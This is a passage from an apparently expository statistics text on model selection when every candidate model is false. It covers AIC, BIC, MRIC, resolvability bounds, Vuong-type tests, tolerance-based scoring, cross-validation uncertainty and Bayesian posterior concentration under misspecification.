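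AIC meets only the first condition. BIC meets the first two, which is enough for nested models such as polynomials of increasing degree. The conditions do not require an accurate correction for misspecification, because log n eventually outgrows any fixed error. If the noise variance in the line example is 9 but the models assume 1, AIC chooses the quadratic in 64% of samples. BIC does so in 38% of samples of 1,000 observations and 22% of samples of a million, and its error rate tends to zero, but very slowly.

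Later work extends these conditions. *PanIC* (2023) covers models in which several parameter values are equally close to the truth, such as the mixtures in the galaxy example. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) covers factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few unobserved ones. The paper proves that, with probability one, a criterion eventually selects the smallest of the models closest to the truth if its penalties grow more slowly than n and the differences between them grow faster than log log n. BIC's penalties meet both conditions.

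The second aim makes sense only if some model has the smallest divergence. No polynomial does for the step function, and perhaps no mixture does for the galaxy velocities. In such cases the model chosen by BIC keeps growing with the sample, though more slowly than the one chosen by AIC.

### When the analyst does not know which case applies

*On model selection from a finite family of possibly misspecified time series* (Hsu, Ing and Tong, 2019) describes a two-step procedure that Ing and Yang proposed separately in 2007. The analyst applies BIC to part of the data and then to all of it. If the two choices agree, some model of fixed size is probably adequate, and the analyst keeps BIC's choice. If they differ, the analyst uses AIC. For the step function, BIC picks degree 7 with 500 observations and degree 9 with 1,000, so the procedure would switch to AIC. If the true curve were a cubic with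 large coefficients, BIC would normally pick degree 3 both times.

Hsu and colleagues wanted a single criterion for a fixed list of models that may all be false. They work with forecasts of a time series by least squares, and show that the expected squared error of a forecast from a fitted model is approximately

M + V/n.

M, the misspecification index, is the average squared error of the best member of the model. V, the variability index, measures how much estimating the coefficients adds to that error. For forecasts one step ahead, V is a trace similar to Takeuchi's. For longer forecasts it has further terms, because the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated. When a time-series model is false, its forecast errors can also be correlated with earlier predictors. Hsu and colleagues found that the extra terms this produces cancel, so the same formula holds whether or not the model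 is true.

Their misspecification-resistant information criterion, MRIC, is

(average squared residual) + (Cₙ/n) × (estimated V),

where Cₙ grows faster than √n but more slowly than n. They prove that, with probability approaching one, MRIC selects a model with the smallest V among those with the smallest M. This holds whether or not the true model is on the list. When the models assume normal errors with a common known variance, squared error and KL divergence rank the models identically, so the result carries over.

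For example, let x₁, x₂ and z be independent standard normal variables, and let y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁z. One candidate predicts y from x₁ alone and the other from x₂ alone. Both have one coefficient and M = 2, but V is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, because the first model's errors are largest at the values of x₁ that most affect its fitted coefficient. With 100 observations, the expected squared errors are about 2.04 and 2.02. AIC and BIC give both models the same penalty, so they select whichever fits the sample better, and each model is chosen about half the time. In 1991, Findley questioned whether a large penalty for parameters makes BIC better than AIC. Among equally close false models, the one with fewer parameters need not have the smaller estimation error.

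MRIC separates such models only by exaggerating the difference between them. In the example, the difference between the two models' average squared residuals varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.45, while the real difference in prediction error is 0.02. So Cₙ would have to exceed about 22 for the penalty to outweigh one standard deviation of noise.

That exaggeration is harmful when the models are not tied. The conditions allow Cₙ = n^0.6, which is 63 for 1,000 observations. With that value, MRIC would choose the straight line for the step function, giving a total divergence of 0.126 nats when the best attainable is 0.025. Hsu and colleagues show that for nested models Cₙ only has to tend to infinity. With Cₙ = log n, MRIC chooses degree 9, as BIC does. The theorem describes what happens as n grows with the list of models fixed, and it does not determine which Cₙ to use for a given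 sample.

### The index of resolvability

The results so far concern limits, and an analyst has one sample of a particular size. Coding theory supplies guarantees that hold at every sample size. Suppose a sender has a countable list of distributions and transmits the data in two parts, first naming a distribution q from the list and then encoding the data with it. Naming q takes L(q) nats. A code that the receiver can decode must satisfy

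Σ exp(−L(q)) ≤ 1,

with the sum over the whole list, so only a few distributions can have short names. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, defined the index of resolvability as

R = min over q of [ D(p0||q) + L(q)/n ].

The first term is the approximation error of q, and the second is the length of its description, L(q), divided by the sample size. With few observations, a simple distribution that is roughly right minimizes the sum. As the sample grows, the minimum shifts to a better approximation with a longer description. Barron and Cover studied the rule that selects the distribution q with the smallest total log loss plus λL(q). They proved that if λ is greater than 1, the index, with λL(q) in place of L(q), bounds the rate at which the selected distribution approaches the truth. For λ = 1, which gives the shortest total description, they proved only a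 weak form of convergence, with no rate.

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, present a version with no unknown constants, which they credit to Jonathan Li's thesis. The analyst selects the distribution q̂ that minimizes the total log loss plus 2L(q). Then, for every n,

E d(p0, q̂) ≤ min over q of [ D(p0||q) + 2L(q)/n ],

where d is a measure of distance related to KL divergence:

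d(p0, q) = −2 log Σ √(p0(x) q(x)).

The theorem does not require p0 to be on the list. The proof is short:

1. For a fixed q, take the square root of the ratio of q's probability for the sample to p0's. Its average over samples is exp(−n d(p0, q)/2). Dividing by this number gives a quantity with average 1.
2. Multiply that quantity by exp(−L(q)) and add up over the list. The average of the sum is at most 1, because the weights add up to at most 1. The term for q̂ is one of the terms in the sum, so its average is also at most 1, even though the data selected q̂.
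3. By Jensen's inequality, the average logarithm of that term is at most zero. Rearranging shows that the average of n d(p0, q̂) is at most the average of log(p0/q̂) for the whole sample plus 2L(q̂).
4. Since q̂ minimizes this last sum, its average is no larger than the average for any fixed q, which is nD(p0||q) + 2L(q).

For a model with parameters, the list contains parameter values rounded to a grid. A spacing of about 1/√n is fine enough, and naming a point on such a grid takes about ½ log n nats per parameter. This is BIC's penalty, so the theorem requires roughly twice BIC's penalty. For the step function with 1,000 observations, that penalty selects degree 5, and the right side of the bound is about 0.09 nats if constants in the code length are left out. The distance d from the truth to the fitted polynomial is at most about 0.026, so the bound holds but is several times too large.

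*From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy* (Zhang, 2006) proves similar bounds for penalties of λL(q) with any λ above 1, again without assuming that the truth is on the list. The constant in the bound grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Zhang gives an example showing that no such bound can hold at λ = 1, even when the truth is on the list.

Suppose there is a huge number of equally likely outcomes and we observe n of them. The list contains the true distribution, with code length log 4, and 2ⁿ others that each spread their probability evenly over a randomly chosen half of the outcomes. With a probability of at least 39%, one of the others gives positive probability to every observation in the sample. Its total log loss is then lower than the true distribution's by n log 2, and its code length is longer by only n log 2 − log 3. The sum of its log loss and code length is therefore lower by log 3 nats,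 although it gives probability zero to half of the possible outcomes. This can happen even though the index of resolvability is at most (log 4)/n. If the code lengths are doubled, the criterion selects the true distribution whenever there are at least four observations.

These bounds are also loose when the true model is small. With a fixed number of parameters, they fall as (log n)/n, while the error of maximum likelihood falls as 1/n. Zhang removes the extra log n factor by counting only the distributions near the truth in the code length. Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, extend the argument to penalties of any size, including none, and obtain the 1/n rate for a class of exponential families.

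### Why the guarantee is not for KL divergence itself

The divergence d on the left side of these bounds is weaker than the KL divergence on the right. When two distributions are close together, d is generally about half the KL divergence. For example, for a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.4, d is 0.010 and the KL divergence is 0.020. But for a fair coin and a model in which heads is certain, d is 0.69 and the KL divergence is infinite.

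Zhang's reason for using a weaker measure, d, is that KL divergence can be infinite. Even a tiny chance of selecting a model that rules out a possible outcome makes the expected KL divergence infinite at every sample size, as with the fair coin that lands heads every time. The measure d penalizes such a model only moderately, so its average remains bounded.

The difference matters more when no model on the list is true. If the truth is on the list, the right side tends to zero and forces q̂ toward p0. If the least divergence on the list is 0.03, the bound allows d to approach 0.03, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.06. So even with unlimited data, the theorem allows the chosen model to be about twice as far from the truth as the best one. Brinda and Klusowski point out known examples in which an estimator covered by the bound never converges to the KL-closest member.

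To obtain a bound on KL divergence, Barron, Huang and colleagues assume that |log(p0/q)| is at most B for every outcome and every q on the list. Then

E D(p0||q̂) ≤ (2 + B) × min over q of [ D(p0||q) + 2L(q)/n ].

If no candidate's probability for any outcome differs from the true one by more than a factor of ten, B is 2.3 and the multiplier is 4.3. Because the multiplier also applies to the approximation error, this inequality bounds the divergence but does not guarantee that the selected model is nearly the best.

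Boundedness is also a strong requirement, since even the log ratio of two normal densities with different means is linear in the outcome and therefore unbounded. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) replaces it with a weaker condition that allows unbounded ratios without slowing the rate of convergence, and illustrates the condition with a normal model whose mean is unknown.

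### Oracle inequalities for KL divergence

An oracle inequality compares a method with the choice of someone who knew the true distribution. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, prove two for the expected KL divergence of a selected and fitted model when all the candidates may be false. Their method is a neural network that takes in a data set and gives a probability for each model, and the network in the proof approximately applies BIC. In outline, for a fixed list of models, the expected divergence is at most

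min over models of [ approximation error + penalty + bias ] + C/√n,

and, if the log-likelihood ratios are bounded, at most

min over models of [ 2 × approximation error + penalty + bias ] + C′(log n)/n.

The penalty rises with the number of parameters. The bias arises because the network estimates parameters by matching averages and then making one correction, which may not lead to the KL-closest member when the model is false.

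The slower rate arises because the difference between two models' average log losses on a sample varies by about 1/√n, so an analyst can easily mistake a slightly worse model for the best one. If the log ratios are bounded, log(p0/q) has a small variance when the model q is close to the truth p0. The noise is then small exactly when the candidates are good, which permits the faster rate, but the bound has to count the approximation error twice to cover candidates that are not good.

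If both constants were 1, the second bound would be lower than the first at 1,000 observations only when the approximation error was below about 0.025 nats, and at 100,000 observations only when it was below about 0.003. If the best model on the list has a fixed approximation error, the first bound therefore becomes the more informative of the two as data accumulate. It is also the only one in which the gap to the best candidate shrinks to zero, provided the bias is negligible. Both bounds apply to a network that Li and Yang construct mathematically. Their guarantees for networks trained on simulated data cover the case in which one candidate is true.

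### The cost of searching many models

A penalty that is right for one comparison is too small when the analyst picks the best of many models. Suppose there are 100 observations with known noise variance, and none of the available predictors has any effect. An analyst compares the model without predictors with each one-predictor model. Each predictor improves the fit by Z²/2 nats, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the analyst compares the largest improvement with the penalty. The table shows how often a useless predictor is selected if the predictors are independent.

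| Predictors tried | AIC | BIC | Extended BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 28% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 96% | 2% |

The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008, adds the logarithm of the number of models of the same size. For a model with s predictors out of p, the total penalty in the version Li and Yang use is

½ (s + 1) log n + log [number of ways to choose s predictors from p],

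where the extra 1 is for the intercept. Li and Yang derive the last term from a prior distribution that gives each model size the same total probability and divides it equally among the models of that size.

The coding argument leads to the same term. Naming one of N equally plausible models takes log N nats, and Barron, Huang and colleagues include this in the code length. This term can exceed the penalty for the parameters. With 200 observations, BIC's penalty for five coefficients is 13 nats, and specifying which five of 3,200 predictors to use adds another 36.

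Polynomials of increasing degree need almost no extra penalty for the number of models, because there is only one model of each size. This is one reason AIC works well for the step function. If the analyst instead considered every subset of the 24 terms up to degree 23, there would be nearly 17 million models, and the penalty would have to be larger to account for them.

Some methods avoid listing the subsets. The lasso, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. For models of a log density built from p terms, counting each term, its negative and zero, Barron, Huang and colleagues prove a resolvability bound when the penalty per observation is at least

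√(2 log(2p)/n)

times that sum, for terms scaled to have a maximum size of 1. Going from 100 available functions to 10,000 raises this multiplier by only about a third.

A penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors relies on the data having thin tails. Heavy tails make large accidental correlations more common, so the penalty has to rise faster. Hsu and colleagues use such a penalty in a method for time series with more predictors than observations. The method repeatedly adds the predictor most correlated with the remaining error, then removes those that do not improve the fit enough to justify their penalty. The penalty per predictor is proportional to p^(2/q), where p is the number of predictors and q is larger when the data have more finite moments. With 1,000 predictors, this factor is about 4 if q is 10 and about 32 if q is 4. Hsu and colleagues prove that the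 method finds the relevant predictors with probability approaching one even when the model is false.

The count of models should include those the analyst tried and discarded. Someone who tests 40 transformations of a dose variable and reports the best three has searched at least 40 models, and a penalty based on only three will make the selected model look closer to the truth than it is.

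## Judging whether one false model is really closer than another

AIC, BIC and cross-validation rank models, but a ranking alone doesn't show how easily another sample could have reversed it. In the coin example, a sample of 50 heads in 100 tosses was about 800 times as probable under the 0.4 model as under the 0.7 model. But a fair coin lands heads 56 or more times in about 14% of samples of 100 tosses, and the 0.7 model then fits better even though it is further from the truth.

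A likelihood ratio of 800 would be stronger evidence if one of the models were true. If the 0.4 model were true, the chance of a ratio of 800 or more in favor of the 0.7 model would be at most 1 in 800. With a fair coin it is 1.8%, about 14 times as large. An analyst who thinks both models are false can't rely on that bound and has to estimate from the data how reliable the ranking is.

### Comparing losses observation by observation

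Suppose the data are normal with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. Two candidate models have the correct standard deviation but the wrong means, 0 and 0.2. The table gives their log losses on three possible observations.

| Observation | Log loss, mean 0 | Log loss, mean 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.419 | 1.639 | −0.220 |
| 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.924 | 0.040 |
| 1.6 | 2.199 | 1.899 | 0.300 |

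The losses vary a lot, mainly because both models predict extreme observations badly, but the differences between the two models' losses vary much less. The true gap between the models is 0.04 nats. With 400 observations, the average difference has a standard error of only 0.01, so the gap is four standard errors wide. Each model's average loss has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so an analyst who looked at those two standard errors separately would conclude that the models were hard to tell apart.

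Subtracting the losses can also increase the uncertainty. The 0.4 and 0.7 coin models err in opposite directions, so a toss that gives one a high loss gives the other a low loss. The standard deviations of their losses are 0.20 and 0.42 nats per toss, and that of the difference is 0.63. In both examples, the analyst needs the standard error of the difference.

### Vuong's test

The best-known test of this kind is due to the economist Quang Vuong. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, took as the null hypothesis that two models are equally close to the true distribution in KL divergence. The comparison is between their KL-closest members, so the hypothesis concerns approximation error, and both models may be false. The analyst proceeds as follows:

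1. Fit both models by maximum likelihood.
2. For each observation, subtract one model's log loss from the other's.
3. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

If the models have no distribution in common, the result, T, is approximately standard normal in large samples under the null hypothesis. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level, and its sign shows which model is closer. For 100 coin tosses with 50 heads, T is 1.07, so the ratio of 800 isn't significant evidence that the 0.4 model is closer. With 200 heads in 400 tosses, T is 2.13, which is significant.

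The normal approximation can fail when models overlap, meaning that they share at least one distribution. If the shared distribution is the closest member of both, the two closest members give every observation the same loss. The difference in their losses then has zero variance, and any difference in the fitted losses comes from estimating the parameters. This happens with the straight line and the quadratic from the earlier example, where the true curve was a line, so the quadratic's total advantage in fit does not grow with the sample size.

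One model is nested in another if it is a special case of it, as the line is of the quadratic. Two nested models can be equally close to the truth only if they have the same closest member, assuming that member is unique. Vuong's test for this case compares twice the total difference in fitted loss with the distribution of a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. The weights come from the matrices J and K, so they allow for misspecification. Software has often applied the normal version of the test to count data to decide whether a model needs an extra source of zeros. This is a mistake, because the model without the extra zeros is nested in the one with them.

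For models that overlap without being nested, Vuong proposed a preliminary test of whether the differences vary at all. The analyst goes on to T only if this test rejects zero variance, and otherwise the comparison stops. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* notes that it is hard to establish how differential equation models overlap, so the preliminary test is often unavoidable.

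### Why the classical test rejects too often

Shi (2014), in *A Nondegenerate Vuong Test*, found that neither the one-step nor the two-step Vuong test reliably keeps its stated error rate. Shi compared two regression models that were equally close to the truth, one with 15 predictors and the other with a single predictor not among those 15, using 1,000 observations. When none of the predictors had any effect, the one-step test at the 5% level rejected the true null hypothesis 32% of the time. When the predictors had a small effect, both tests rejected it 15% of the time.

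Overfitting explains much of the excess. When no predictor matters, estimating 14 more coefficients makes the larger model's total fitted loss about 7 nats lower than the smaller model's on average. The estimated standard error of the total difference is around 4 nats, so T is centered near 1.75 instead of at zero, and the test tends to favor the larger model.

Shi's modified test corrects this bias, adjusts the estimated variance and finds the critical value by simulation. It keeps its error rate close to the stated level in large samples, whether or not the models overlap. Shi applied it to data on voter turnout, where it could lead to different conclusions from the classical tests. Shi also describes an alternative by Schennach and Wilhelm, which splits the sample and uses the ordinary normal critical value. That test is easier to compute but less likely to detect a real difference.

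Golden (2000), in *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models*, extends the test to differences in most model selection criteria, so an analyst can compare penalized losses. *Model Selection in Panel Data Models* (2026) generalizes the test to repeated observations on the same people or firms, and *Model selection tests for truncated vine copulas under nested hypotheses* (2025) applies it to models of how several variables depend on one another.

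A test that allows for misspecification doesn't always perform much better than one that doesn't. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) simulated models of answers to test questions. Vuong's tests and the traditional likelihood ratio test were both robust to minor misspecification. When the larger model was severely misspecified, Vuong's tests did not do substantially better than the likelihood ratio test.

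*J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) points out that Vuong's test compares only two models and cannot show that both are misspecified. For an analyst who already believes that every candidate is false, the first limit matters more.

The null hypothesis that the two models are equally close to the truth is also a problem, because two different false models almost never are. With enough data, the test will nearly always find a difference, however small. An analyst who wants a simple model needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter.

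### A tolerance for near-best models

Choi and colleagues compare any number of models at once and let the analyst decide how large a difference matters. They make a table of log losses, with a row for each of the n observations and a column for each of the K fitted models, and treat it as data. The true mean of a column is the divergence of that model's closest member plus the entropy of p0, so the K means give the divergences up to a common constant.

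The method has five steps:

1. Fit each model, usually by maximum likelihood.
2. Fill in the table, adding d/(2n) to every entry in the column of a model with d parameters.
3. Treat the rows as draws from a K-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance. Bayes' theorem with a weak prior then gives a posterior distribution for the K means, from which the analyst draws, say, 1,000 sets of values.
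4. In each draw, accept every model whose mean is within a tolerance δ of the lowest, and note the smallest complexity among the accepted models. Complexity is usually the number of parameters.
5. Score each model by how often its complexity is the one noted in step 4, multiplied by a factor that is smaller for models that fit worse than others of the same complexity.

The correction d/(2n) is half of AIC's correction per observation. It adjusts for fitting and evaluating each model on the same sample, but not for estimation error on new data, because the comparison is between the closest members of each model. Choi and colleagues derive the correction by treating each model as correct, but report that it still works well in their examples.

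The losses need not be normal, because the posterior depends on the table only through the column averages and their covariances, and the averages are approximately normal in large samples by the central limit theorem. The covariances determine how precisely the analyst knows the differences between columns.

### Ties and the soft minimum

A simpler version of step 5 would give all the credit in each draw to the best-fitting model of the chosen complexity. Choi and colleagues show why this fails when models tie. In their example, three models are equally complex and equally close to the truth. The estimated means of models A and B vary ten times as much as that of model C and move in nearly opposite directions. When A's estimate is too high, B's is too low, so one of the two almost always falls below C's. This rule therefore gives A and B probabilities of about 0.48 each and C about 0.04.

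More data don't solve this. When two models are tied, the share of the credit that the hard rule gives one of them approaches, as the sample grows, a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One large sample might give that model 0.9 and another 0.2.

Choi and colleagues instead multiply by the average over draws of

exp(−n^0.45 × gap),

where the gap is the difference between the model's mean and the lowest mean at the same complexity. For a gap of 0.045 nats, this factor is about 0.48 with 500 observations and 0.13 with 5,000. A real gap eventually drives it to zero. If two models tie, the estimated gap shrinks faster than n^0.45 grows, so the factor tends to 1 for both. The scores therefore need not add up to 1.

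As the sample grows, the score provably tends to 1 for the closest of the simplest models within the tolerance δ, including any ties, and to 0 for the rest. The proof assumes that no model's divergence exceeds the smallest one by exactly δ.

### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance in nats is hard to interpret, so Choi and colleagues rescale it. They add a deliberately poor baseline, such as a regression without predictors, and define

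τ = δ / (baseline's expected log loss − lowest expected log loss among the candidates).

The denominator is the improvement in KL divergence from the baseline to the best candidate. A model within the tolerance τ achieves at least a fraction 1 − τ of that improvement, so a τ of 0.05 means giving up at most 5% of it for a simpler model. If τ is above 1, even the baseline is acceptable.

For the step function, a normal distribution centered at zero can serve as the baseline, with a divergence of 0.5 nats. If the candidates are polynomials up to degree 9, the smallest approximation error is 0.030. A tolerance of 0.02 then admits the degree 5 polynomial, whose error is 0.049, and τ is about 0.04.

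The choice depends on the list of candidates. Adding polynomials up to degree 23 lowers the smallest error to 0.013, and the same tolerance then requires degree 9. The tolerance also doesn't change with the sample size. With 1,000 observations, degree 5 has a total divergence of 0.052 nats, compared with 0.025 for degree 23. An analyst who wants the best predictions has no reason to accept the larger divergence, but one who wants a curve that is easy to describe might.

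### Galaxies, plankton and trout

Choi and colleagues applied their method to the galaxy velocities, for which the usual criteria kept adding components. They considered mixtures of one to ten components, with a uniform distribution over the observed range of velocities as the baseline, and tried tolerances of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 nats. For each tolerance, the scores converged on a single number of components as the sample grew, and smaller tolerances led to more components. With 4,000 galaxies, more than eight components were necessary only when τ was below 0.01.

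The improvement behind this figure is relative to the best mixture with at most ten components. The usual posterior was spread over 10 to 25 components at the same sample size, so the figure doesn't show how much closer a mixture of 20 would come. It does show that going from eight components to ten gains very little.

In their second example, the true distribution is known. The data are six-dimensional normal vectors with independent components of variance 1 and a mean of (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0). Each of the seven candidate models estimates some of the six means and fixes the others at zero.

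| Model | Means it estimates | Smallest divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, fourth | 0.705 |
| 2 | first, second | 0.330 |
| 3 | first, second, fifth | 0.250 |
| 4 | first, second, fourth | 0.205 |
| 5 | first, second, third | 0.205 |
| 6 | first to fifth | 0 |
| 7 | all six | 0 |

With δ = 0.75 every model is acceptable, and model 2 scores highest because it is the closer of the two simplest. With δ = 0.26 the two-parameter models are no longer acceptable, and models 4 and 5 tie for the top score. With δ = 0.05 only models 6 and 7 are acceptable, and model 6 scores higher because it is simpler.

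Choi and colleagues used 50 data sets at each of three sample sizes (50, 500 and 5,000) and measured how far each method's weights were from the correct answer for the given tolerance. Their method had the smallest average error. AIC, BIC and the usual posterior were competitive only at δ = 0.05, partly because the correct answer at the larger tolerances is a simpler, less accurate model, which those methods are not designed to find. A version of their method that ignored the covariances between columns was generally worse, especially at the smallest tolerance.

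The method also worked here in a case that its theorems don't cover. Models 6 and 7 have the same closest member because the true sixth mean is zero. Their columns would be identical at the pseudo-true values, but the theorems require a covariance matrix without such duplicates. The tolerance makes this less serious than it is for Vuong's test, because the analyst only has to decide whether the difference is below δ, not whether it is exactly zero.

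Choi and colleagues compared nine standard curves for how plankton growth depends on temperature, using 148 growth rates measured at ten temperatures. At τ = 0.1%, the most flexible curves, with six or seven parameters, scored highest. At 5% and 10%, curves with four or five parameters scored highest, and at 25% a curve with three did. Two of the three-parameter curves scored poorly at every tolerance. Choi and colleagues measured τ against a model with a separate mean at each temperature instead of against the best of the nine curves, so the scale did not depend on which curves were compared. An assessor with several animals at each dose could do the same.

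The last application concerned the number of ancestral populations of 8,454 brook trout. A common rule of thumb, which looks for a sharp bend in the log-likelihood, picked two. According to Choi and colleagues, two populations gave about 40% of the possible improvement over the baseline, but one gave nearly as much, and four gave 65%.

### Limits of the method

The method assumes independent observations. The trout came from several streams, and if fish from the same stream are related, the sample contains less information than its size suggests and the posterior will be too narrow. The method also requires accurate parameter estimates and log losses with finite variance. Choi and colleagues warn that it can be unstable or overconfident when these conditions fail.

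A long list of candidates also causes difficulty, because the analyst has to fit every model and the covariance matrix for 100 models has 5,050 separate entries. Choi and colleagues suggest that grouping similar columns might help but leave this for future work.

The analyst also has to choose δ and the measure of complexity. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for a range of tolerances. Two older approaches avoid choosing δ. The one-standard-error rule takes the simplest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The model confidence set, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011, drops clearly inferior models one at a time until the rest contain the best with a chosen level of confidence. In both, the allowance for error generally shrinks as the sample grows, so a large enough sample will rule out a slightly worse simple model that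 a fixed δ would keep.

### The standard error of cross-validated differences

Leave-one-out cross-validation also gives a log loss for each observation and model. An analyst can subtract one model's losses from the other's, add up the differences, and estimate the standard error of the total as √n times the standard deviation of the differences. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found that this standard error can be unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when the sample is small.

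The line and the quadratic show what goes wrong with similar models. Let Z measure how far chance has pushed the quadratic's extra coefficient from zero, in standard errors. In large samples:

- Leave-one-out estimates the quadratic's total lead as about Z²/2 − 1 nats.
- Its true lead on n new observations is −Z²/2, because the extra coefficient should be zero.
- The error in the estimate is therefore Z² − 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.41.
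- The usual formula gives a standard error of about |Z|, which is below 0.7 in half of all samples.

If Z is 0.2, the line's true lead is 0.02 nats, but leave-one-out estimates it at 0.98 nats with a standard error of about 0.2, which looks like a clear result. The estimate and the true lead also move in opposite directions, because a sample that happens to suggest a curve makes the fitted quadratic look better but predict worse.

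A larger sample doesn't fix this, because none of these quantities depends on n. Sivula and colleagues prove that the absolute skewness of the error tends to 2.83, whereas a normal distribution has none. But if the extra coefficient is not zero, the skewness disappears as the sample grows. In their simulations, the normal approximation was good with 128 observations, an extra coefficient of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1. The Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the observations at random, did no better than the normal approximation.

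Choosing the wrong model matters little when the models predict almost equally well. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, suggest extra care when the total difference is less than about 4 nats. For nested models, Sivula and colleagues recommend looking at the posterior distribution of the extra parameters, which may show more about how the models differ.

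Outliers are a more serious problem for anyone who expects every candidate to be false. Sivula and colleagues shifted one observation by 20 standard deviations and found that this could considerably bias the estimated difference between models, making it look larger or smaller or reversing its sign, depending on the case. They advise checking and improving the models before comparing them by cross-validation. An analyst might, for example, replace normal noise with a heavier-tailed distribution.

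### Reporting the winner's score

The best of many scores is often lucky, so the chosen model's score is usually too good. McLatchie and Vehtari call this selection-induced bias. It occurs even if each model's score is an unbiased estimate. It is usually negligible with two models but grows with the number of candidates.

Their correction starts from a baseline model and the estimated lead of each of K candidates over it. If no candidate is really better, they treat the leads as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest lead to expect by chance is then approximately

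σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the value that a standard normal variable falls below with the stated probability.

| Candidates | Largest lead by chance | If σ = 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67σ | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.64σ | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.58σ | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.29σ | 6.6 |

McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the upper half of the observed leads. If the best lead is below the threshold, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent. In a simulation with 100 observations and no useful predictors, the formula closely matched the average best lead over 100 data sets.

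An inflated score doesn't always mean a bad choice. In another simulation, one predictor had a real effect and the rest had none. With 100 candidates and an outcome variance of 1, the winner's score was clearly too high until the real coefficient reached about 0.3. Yet at every effect size, the chosen model predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate. The harm in that case would come from reporting the score as the model's expected performance.

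The bias can build up in a forward search, which adds the best remaining predictor at each step. The estimated score then often rises to a peak at an intermediate model size and falls back toward the full model's score. McLatchie and Vehtari take such a peak as a sign that selection has inflated the scores.

Their formula assumes that the leads are independent and not too heavy-tailed. Their check on the tail needs at least ten candidates. If the check fails, they recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each fold, or a bootstrap correction. Both take much more computation.

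## What Bayesian model probabilities do when every candidate is false

Many analysts rank models by posterior model probability instead of by a penalized log loss. They multiply each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the data under that candidate, then rescale the results to add up to one. If one candidate is true, each result is the probability that the candidate is true. The same calculation still works when every candidate is false, and in large samples the probability usually concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence. But in samples of ordinary size, it often concentrates on one model long before the data justify it.

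### Why the probability gathers on the closest candidates

For two candidates with nothing to estimate, Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(n × gap in average log loss),

where the gap is measured on the n observations. As n grows, the gap approaches the difference between the candidates' KL divergences, so the odds in favor of the closer one grow exponentially. If an analyst gives the 0.4 and 0.7 coin models equal probabilities and 100 tosses come up 50 heads, the 0.4 model ends with a probability of 0.999, although it is false.

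In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved the general result for independent observations. As the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the distributions closest to the truth among those the prior allows, a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set is a single point, the true parameter value, when the model is true, but it may contain several points when the model is false. Berk gave an example with several points in which the posterior does not converge.

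Models with free parameters are compared by the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which BIC approximates, so the odds between two models still depend mainly on n times the difference in their approximation errors. *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (Chib, Shin and Simoni, 2016) extends the result to models that specify only certain averages, such as an average regression error of zero, and leave the rest of the distribution open. When all the models compared are misspecified, the paper's Bayesian criterion selects the one closest to the truth in KL divergence.

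### Conditions for concentration

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, cover much larger models, such as all smooth regression curves. Besides independent observations and a closest distribution with finite divergence, their main theorem has two requirements:

- **Prior mass.** The prior must give enough probability to distributions whose divergence is close to the smallest possible. Otherwise the data would have to overcome a very low starting probability.
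- **Entropy.** The model must not contain too many distributions that differ from the closest one. With enough of them, some will fit the sample well by luck.

If both conditions hold for a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, the posterior probability of everything outside a fixed multiple of that radius around the closest distribution tends to zero. In regression, for example, the posterior from a model with normal errors still concentrates around the right curve when the real errors are not normal, much as least squares still estimates that curve correctly.

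The entropy condition is harder to satisfy when the model is false. The analyst has to cover the poor distributions with groups that the data can distinguish from the one closest to the truth, and each group must include all mixtures of its members, even those outside the model. The condition is much simpler if the model is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Most statistical models are not convex. For example, a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal.

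Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the assumption of independent observations. He measures closeness by the KL divergence rate, the divergence between the true and modelled distributions of a whole series, divided by its length. He assumes that each candidate's average log loss per observation converges, and adds conditions on how quickly it does so in different parts of the model. The posterior then concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence rate.

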